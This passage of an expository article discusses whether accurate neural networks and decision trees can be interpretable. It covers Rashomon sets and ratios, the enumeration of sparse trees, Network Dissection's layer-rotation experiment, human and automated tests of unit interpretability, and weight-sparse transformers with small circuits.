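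One way to reduce this advantage is to hide the task. Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the secret rules used to label their training data. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, an image network, but Casper marked their solution to the second, a transformer, as "solved" with an asterisk. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report that they understood how the transformer assigns its labels but could not recover the rule, and they argue that the network never learned it.

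## Interpretable networks among equally accurate ones

All the attempts so far start from the network that training happened to produce. If nobody can explain that network, another model with the same accuracy might still be readable. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same accuracy. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

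### The Rashomon set and its ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ},

where L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of examples it gets wrong, and θ is a chosen margin. If the best model in the class gets 10% of the examples wrong and the margin is five percentage points, every model with an error of at most 15% belongs to the set.

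The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class in the Rashomon set. Like any claim about "most models", it depends on the measure used. For the neuron with two inputs that had to match two examples, the ratio for a perfect fit is 30.4% under random weights, but 4/14 (28.6%) if each function the neuron can compute counts equally. Semenova and colleagues warn that redundant weights can distort the ratio because they add volume without adding new functions.

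### The argument for a simpler model

If the Rashomon set is large, Semenova and colleagues argue, it probably contains a simpler model. Finding the most accurate small tree or short list of rules can take an enormous amount of computing, so it helps to know beforehand that the search is likely to succeed. They compare a complex class with a simple class inside it. For example, the complex class might contain all linear models, and the simple one only those with a few whole-number coefficients. One version of the argument has four premises:

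1. Every accurate model in the complex class has a simple model close to it.
2. Models that are close together have similar losses.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain many separate neighbourhoods.
4. The simple class is limited enough that a model's performance on the training data is a good guide to its performance on new data.

Suppose that moving one unit of distance changes the loss by at most 0.2, and that every accurate model lies within 0.1 units of a simple one. Replacing an accurate model with its simple neighbour then raises the loss by at most 0.02. If the best complex model has a loss of 0.10, its simple neighbour has a loss of at most 0.12. With a margin of 0.05, the set of accurate models includes those with a loss of up to 0.15, so the simple neighbour belongs to it. A larger set has room for more neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood well inside the set contains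 at least one simple model.

For neural networks, the first premise is the hardest to satisfy. In its support, Semenova and colleagues cite a result about approximating a smooth function with a piecewise constant one, such as a decision tree computes. With N pieces and d inputs, the guaranteed error is proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is a factor of 1,024 for ten inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. A tree with that many leaves would be accurate but too large for anyone to read.

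The proofs also don't show whether people can understand the simpler models, because "simpler" here means only that a model belongs to a more limited class.

### A numerical example

Another version of the argument replaces the first two premises with the assumption that the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. Semenova and colleagues admit that this assumption is artificial, but it makes the probabilities easy to calculate.

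Suppose there are 100,000 models, of which 526 are simple and 1,000 are nearly as accurate as the best, so the Rashomon ratio is 1%. Each simple model has a 99% chance of not being one of the 1,000, so the chance that none of the 526 is among them is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. According to Semenova and colleagues, 526 simple models are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability, after also allowing for bad luck in the training data. The number needed falls to 104 if the ratio is 5% and rises to 5,156 if it is 0.1%.

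Simple accurate models can exist without being common, as in the same example. On average, about five of the 526 simple models are accurate, and the other 995 or so accurate models are not simple. Simple models therefore make up about 0.5% of the Rashomon set, the same share as in the whole class. A larger Rashomon set makes it more likely that at least one accurate model is simple, but it does not raise the proportion of accurate models that are simple.

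### Experiments on tables of data

Semenova and colleagues tested their ideas on 38 public datasets, most of them tables with 15 to 25 columns. They trained five standard kinds of model on each, from logistic regression, a linear model, to large collections of decision trees. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees with seven levels of tests for each split of the data and used a margin of five percentage points.

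On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five kinds of model performed about equally well, usually within five percentage points of each other, so the simpler kinds lost little accuracy. All five also did about as well on new data as on the training data. They also did well on some datasets with small ratios, perhaps partly because the ratio is hard to measure.

Even the "large" ratios were only about one tree in 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰. The choice of measure may explain much of why they are so small. A full tree with seven levels has 128 leaves, and if each leaf gets a random yes or no, all 128 answers are right only once in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) draws. The ratios differ between datasets, but a randomly chosen tree has no realistic chance of being accurate on any of them.

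For tabular data, these results support looking for a simple model before settling for a complicated one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that seven-level trees may not represent other models well on other kinds of data, such as images.

### Listing every good small tree

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues were the first to do this for a class of models this complicated, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). Ten true-or-false inputs already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees with at most four levels of tests, so a program cannot check them one by one.

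Their program scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for every leaf, and keeps all trees whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. It saves time by discarding whole families of trees. For example, suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, the best score is 0.20 and the program accepts scores up to 10% higher, so the limit is 0.22. If a partly built tree has six leaves and the finished ones already misclassify 17% of the examples, its score is at least 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.23. Adding tests cannot correct the errors in the finished leaves and can only increase the penalty, so the program rejects this tree and every tree that extends it.

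On a dataset with 169 examples and 11 inputs, the program found about 10⁸ good trees in roughly 46 seconds. On data about whether people were arrested again within two years, it found 10¹² under a looser limit. Ordinary methods found very few of these trees. On the small dataset, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different trees in the same 46 seconds, and methods that train trees on random parts of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not good enough for the Rashomon set. The models a training method tends to find can therefore be a tiny and unrepresentative part of all the good ones.

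The leaf penalty keeps every tree on the list small. With a limit of 0.22 and a penalty of 0.01, no tree can have more than 22 leaves. These counts show that a problem can have a hundred million small, accurate trees, but they don't show how common readable models are among all accurate ones.

Equally good trees can also rely on different information. In the arrest data, some good trees depended heavily on a person's earlier offences, while others depended on them much less. Each tree is easy to read, but it explains only its own predictions, so a readable tree that matches an opaque network's accuracy does not show how the network works.

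### Simple models are not a random sample

Simple models must be far more likely to be accurate than models drawn at random from a much larger class, because they often do well in practice even though the measured proportions of accurate models are tiny. If one model in 10³⁹ is accurate and the simple class contains about 10²¹ small trees, a random draw of that many models would contain an average of about 10⁻¹⁸ accurate ones. The two figures come from different datasets, so this calculation is only an illustration.

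*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that the Rashomon ratio fell across 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models became more complex. One reason is that trees with more leaves allow more combinations of yes-or-no answers. A tree with two leaves allows four, and one with four leaves allows 16. If only one combination is accurate in each case, the accurate share drops from a quarter to a sixteenth.

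But complex models can still make up most of the Rashomon set, because there are so many more of them. Semenova and colleagues consider a series of ever larger classes in which each step adds at least C times as many accurate models as the step before. With T steps, starting from a single simple model, the set contains at least

1 + C + C² + … + C^(T−1) = (C^T − 1)/(C − 1)

models. If C is 10 and there are seven steps, that is 1,111,111 models, of which only one comes from the simplest class. They use this growth to argue that the Rashomon set can be large. It also means that a simple model can exist in the set while almost every other accurate model is more complicated.

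Whether a typical accurate model is interpretable depends on how much each model counts. Counting every decision tree equally favours complicated trees. Choosing a neural network's weights at random favours simple functions, but not weights that people can read.

### From trees to neural networks

For large neural networks, the Rashomon ratio is also less informative about the problem. Semenova and colleagues define a second ratio that counts patterns of answers instead of models, so models that give the same answers on all the training examples count once. This avoids the distortion from redundant weights. But they show that as a class of models grows until it can produce every possible pattern, this ratio approaches a value that depends only on the number of examples and the margin. With 100 examples and a margin of five percentage points, about 79 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or one in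 1.6 × 10²², have at most five errors. This figure is the same whether the examples follow a simple rule or have random labels, so it cannot indicate whether a readable model exists.

Instead of a ratio, researchers can compare the parts of networks that perform equally well.

### Rotating a layer

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied two versions of one network that computed exactly the same function, and found far fewer readable units in one of them. The network was AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise kinds of places. They compared its units with pictures in which people had outlined more than a thousand kinds of object, part, material, texture, scene and colour.

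For each unit, they marked the areas of the pictures where its activity was in the top 0.5%, and measured the overlap with each labelled concept as

(area in both) / (area in either).

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a lamp detector even though 90% of the area it marks contains no lamp. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 600, and 100 pixels are in both areas, the overlap is 100/1,500, or about 0.067. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

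They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, the last one that keeps track of positions in the image. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of units. With two units, one with activity a for lamps and one with activity b for bicycles, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

Both new units respond to lamps and bicycles, but reversing the rotation recovers a and b exactly. The original network computes g(f(x)), where f(x) is the layer's activity for image x and g is the rest of the network. If the new network applies the rotation Q to get Qf(x), then undoes it before applying g, its output is the same as the original's for every image.

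The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This result is strong evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

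Among all rotated versions of AlexNet, a readable model exists, but readable models are uncommon. All the versions are equally accurate, yet one drawn at random has lost most of its detectors. However, undoing the rotation takes an extra linear step that AlexNet does not have, so the rotated versions are not other settings of AlexNet's own weights.

The result also depends on looking at one unit at a time. Rotation preserves all the information, so a researcher who searches for combinations of units could in principle find the lamp detector again. Olah and colleagues use a looser standard that also accepts combinations of units. By that standard, rotation makes a network harder to study but not less interpretable.

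### What training tends to produce

Random rotations rarely have many detectors, but training consistently produced many. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random weights, and each run reached about the same accuracy and a similar number of detectors. Training therefore tends to produce versions in which single units match concepts, at least for this architecture and task.

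Other changes to training altered the number of detectors with little effect on accuracy.

| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated from new random weights | 50.0% | Similar number |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | Fewer for objects, more for textures |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Dropout switches off random units during training. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread, and Bau and colleagues suspect that this lets training rotate the layer more easily. The most accurate of these networks had the fewest readable units. The difference in accuracy is only half a percentage point, but someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the least readable network.

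A modified AlexNet with 768 units in the last convolutional layer instead of 256 had detectors for many more concepts, and its accuracy was about half a percentage point below that of the standard network. Using 1,024 or 2,048 units hardly increased the number of distinct concepts beyond that.

### Asking people about single units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used people instead of labelled concepts to test whether units are understandable. They drew 767 units at random from nine image models. For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new pictures would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The main analysis uses the roughly 76,000 responses that passed quality checks, out of more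 than 130,000 from over 1,900 people.

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Their accuracy on a standard test ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants scored around 80% on the units of every model. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret.

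The high scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new pictures were those that activated the unit most and least. In another experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme pictures, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, and performance dropped sharply. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, participants did little better than guessing. The units that were easiest to understand with the most extreme pictures did not reliably remain easy with less extreme ones.

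An explanation that works only for the few pictures that activate a unit most leaves out most of what the unit does. The typical unit in these nine models is interpretable in the sense that people can tell the pictures that activate it most from those that activate it least, but probably not in the sense that they can predict its response to ordinary pictures.

These results and those of Bau and colleagues, who found detectors for more concepts in deeper networks, can both be true. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts in one layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people understood an average unit. A layer can cover more concepts without its average unit becoming any clearer. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the nine models to compare sizes and designs, so the average across them is not an estimate for vision models in general.

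### Automating the survey

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic score so that several hundred models could be surveyed. The score correlates well with the human results and, according to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also reproduces the human study's ranking of models.

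An automatic score of this kind comes closer than anything else so far to a census of trained networks. It covers models that people chose to build and publish, however, which is a different population from all accurate settings of one architecture's weights. And because it imitates the human test, it probably shares that test's weakness with less extreme pictures. (Automatic scores for language models had a further problem, since networks with random weights could pass.)

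### Training with mostly zero weights

Engineers can also train for readability directly. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections for a researcher to follow.

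Gao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary "dense" ones on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or double quotation mark should end a piece of text in a program. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its error below a target, and replaced each removed part's activity with its average. They then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

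One circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark it writes.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on the examples used to find it.

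Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. Even in these models, some concepts are spread over several units that also have other functions. They concede that small circuits are only a stand-in for human understanding.

### What the sparse models cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that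 "fundamentally defy simple description".

A sparse model can be as accurate as a dense one without being a practical replacement. Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends only on its accuracy, not on how hard it is to find or run.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons and line breaks. They call these results preliminary.

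### A change in what is typical

When weights are initialised at random from a bell curve, the probability that any given weight is exactly zero is nil, so a network in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero also has no chance of occurring. Yet the training procedure of Gao and colleagues produces such a network every time. A particular training method can therefore consistently produce networks with a property that is extremely rare among possible networks.

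*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined the weights of sparse models one at a time. It compared the sparse code model with a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and used the dense model Pythia 70M as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

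The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, since they do nothing. This is reasonable but makes the overall share less informative. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, at least 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if nobody can explain any of the others. The share among non-zero weights is a better test. Even a high share there would not fully explain the network, because one weight can play different roles in many circuits.
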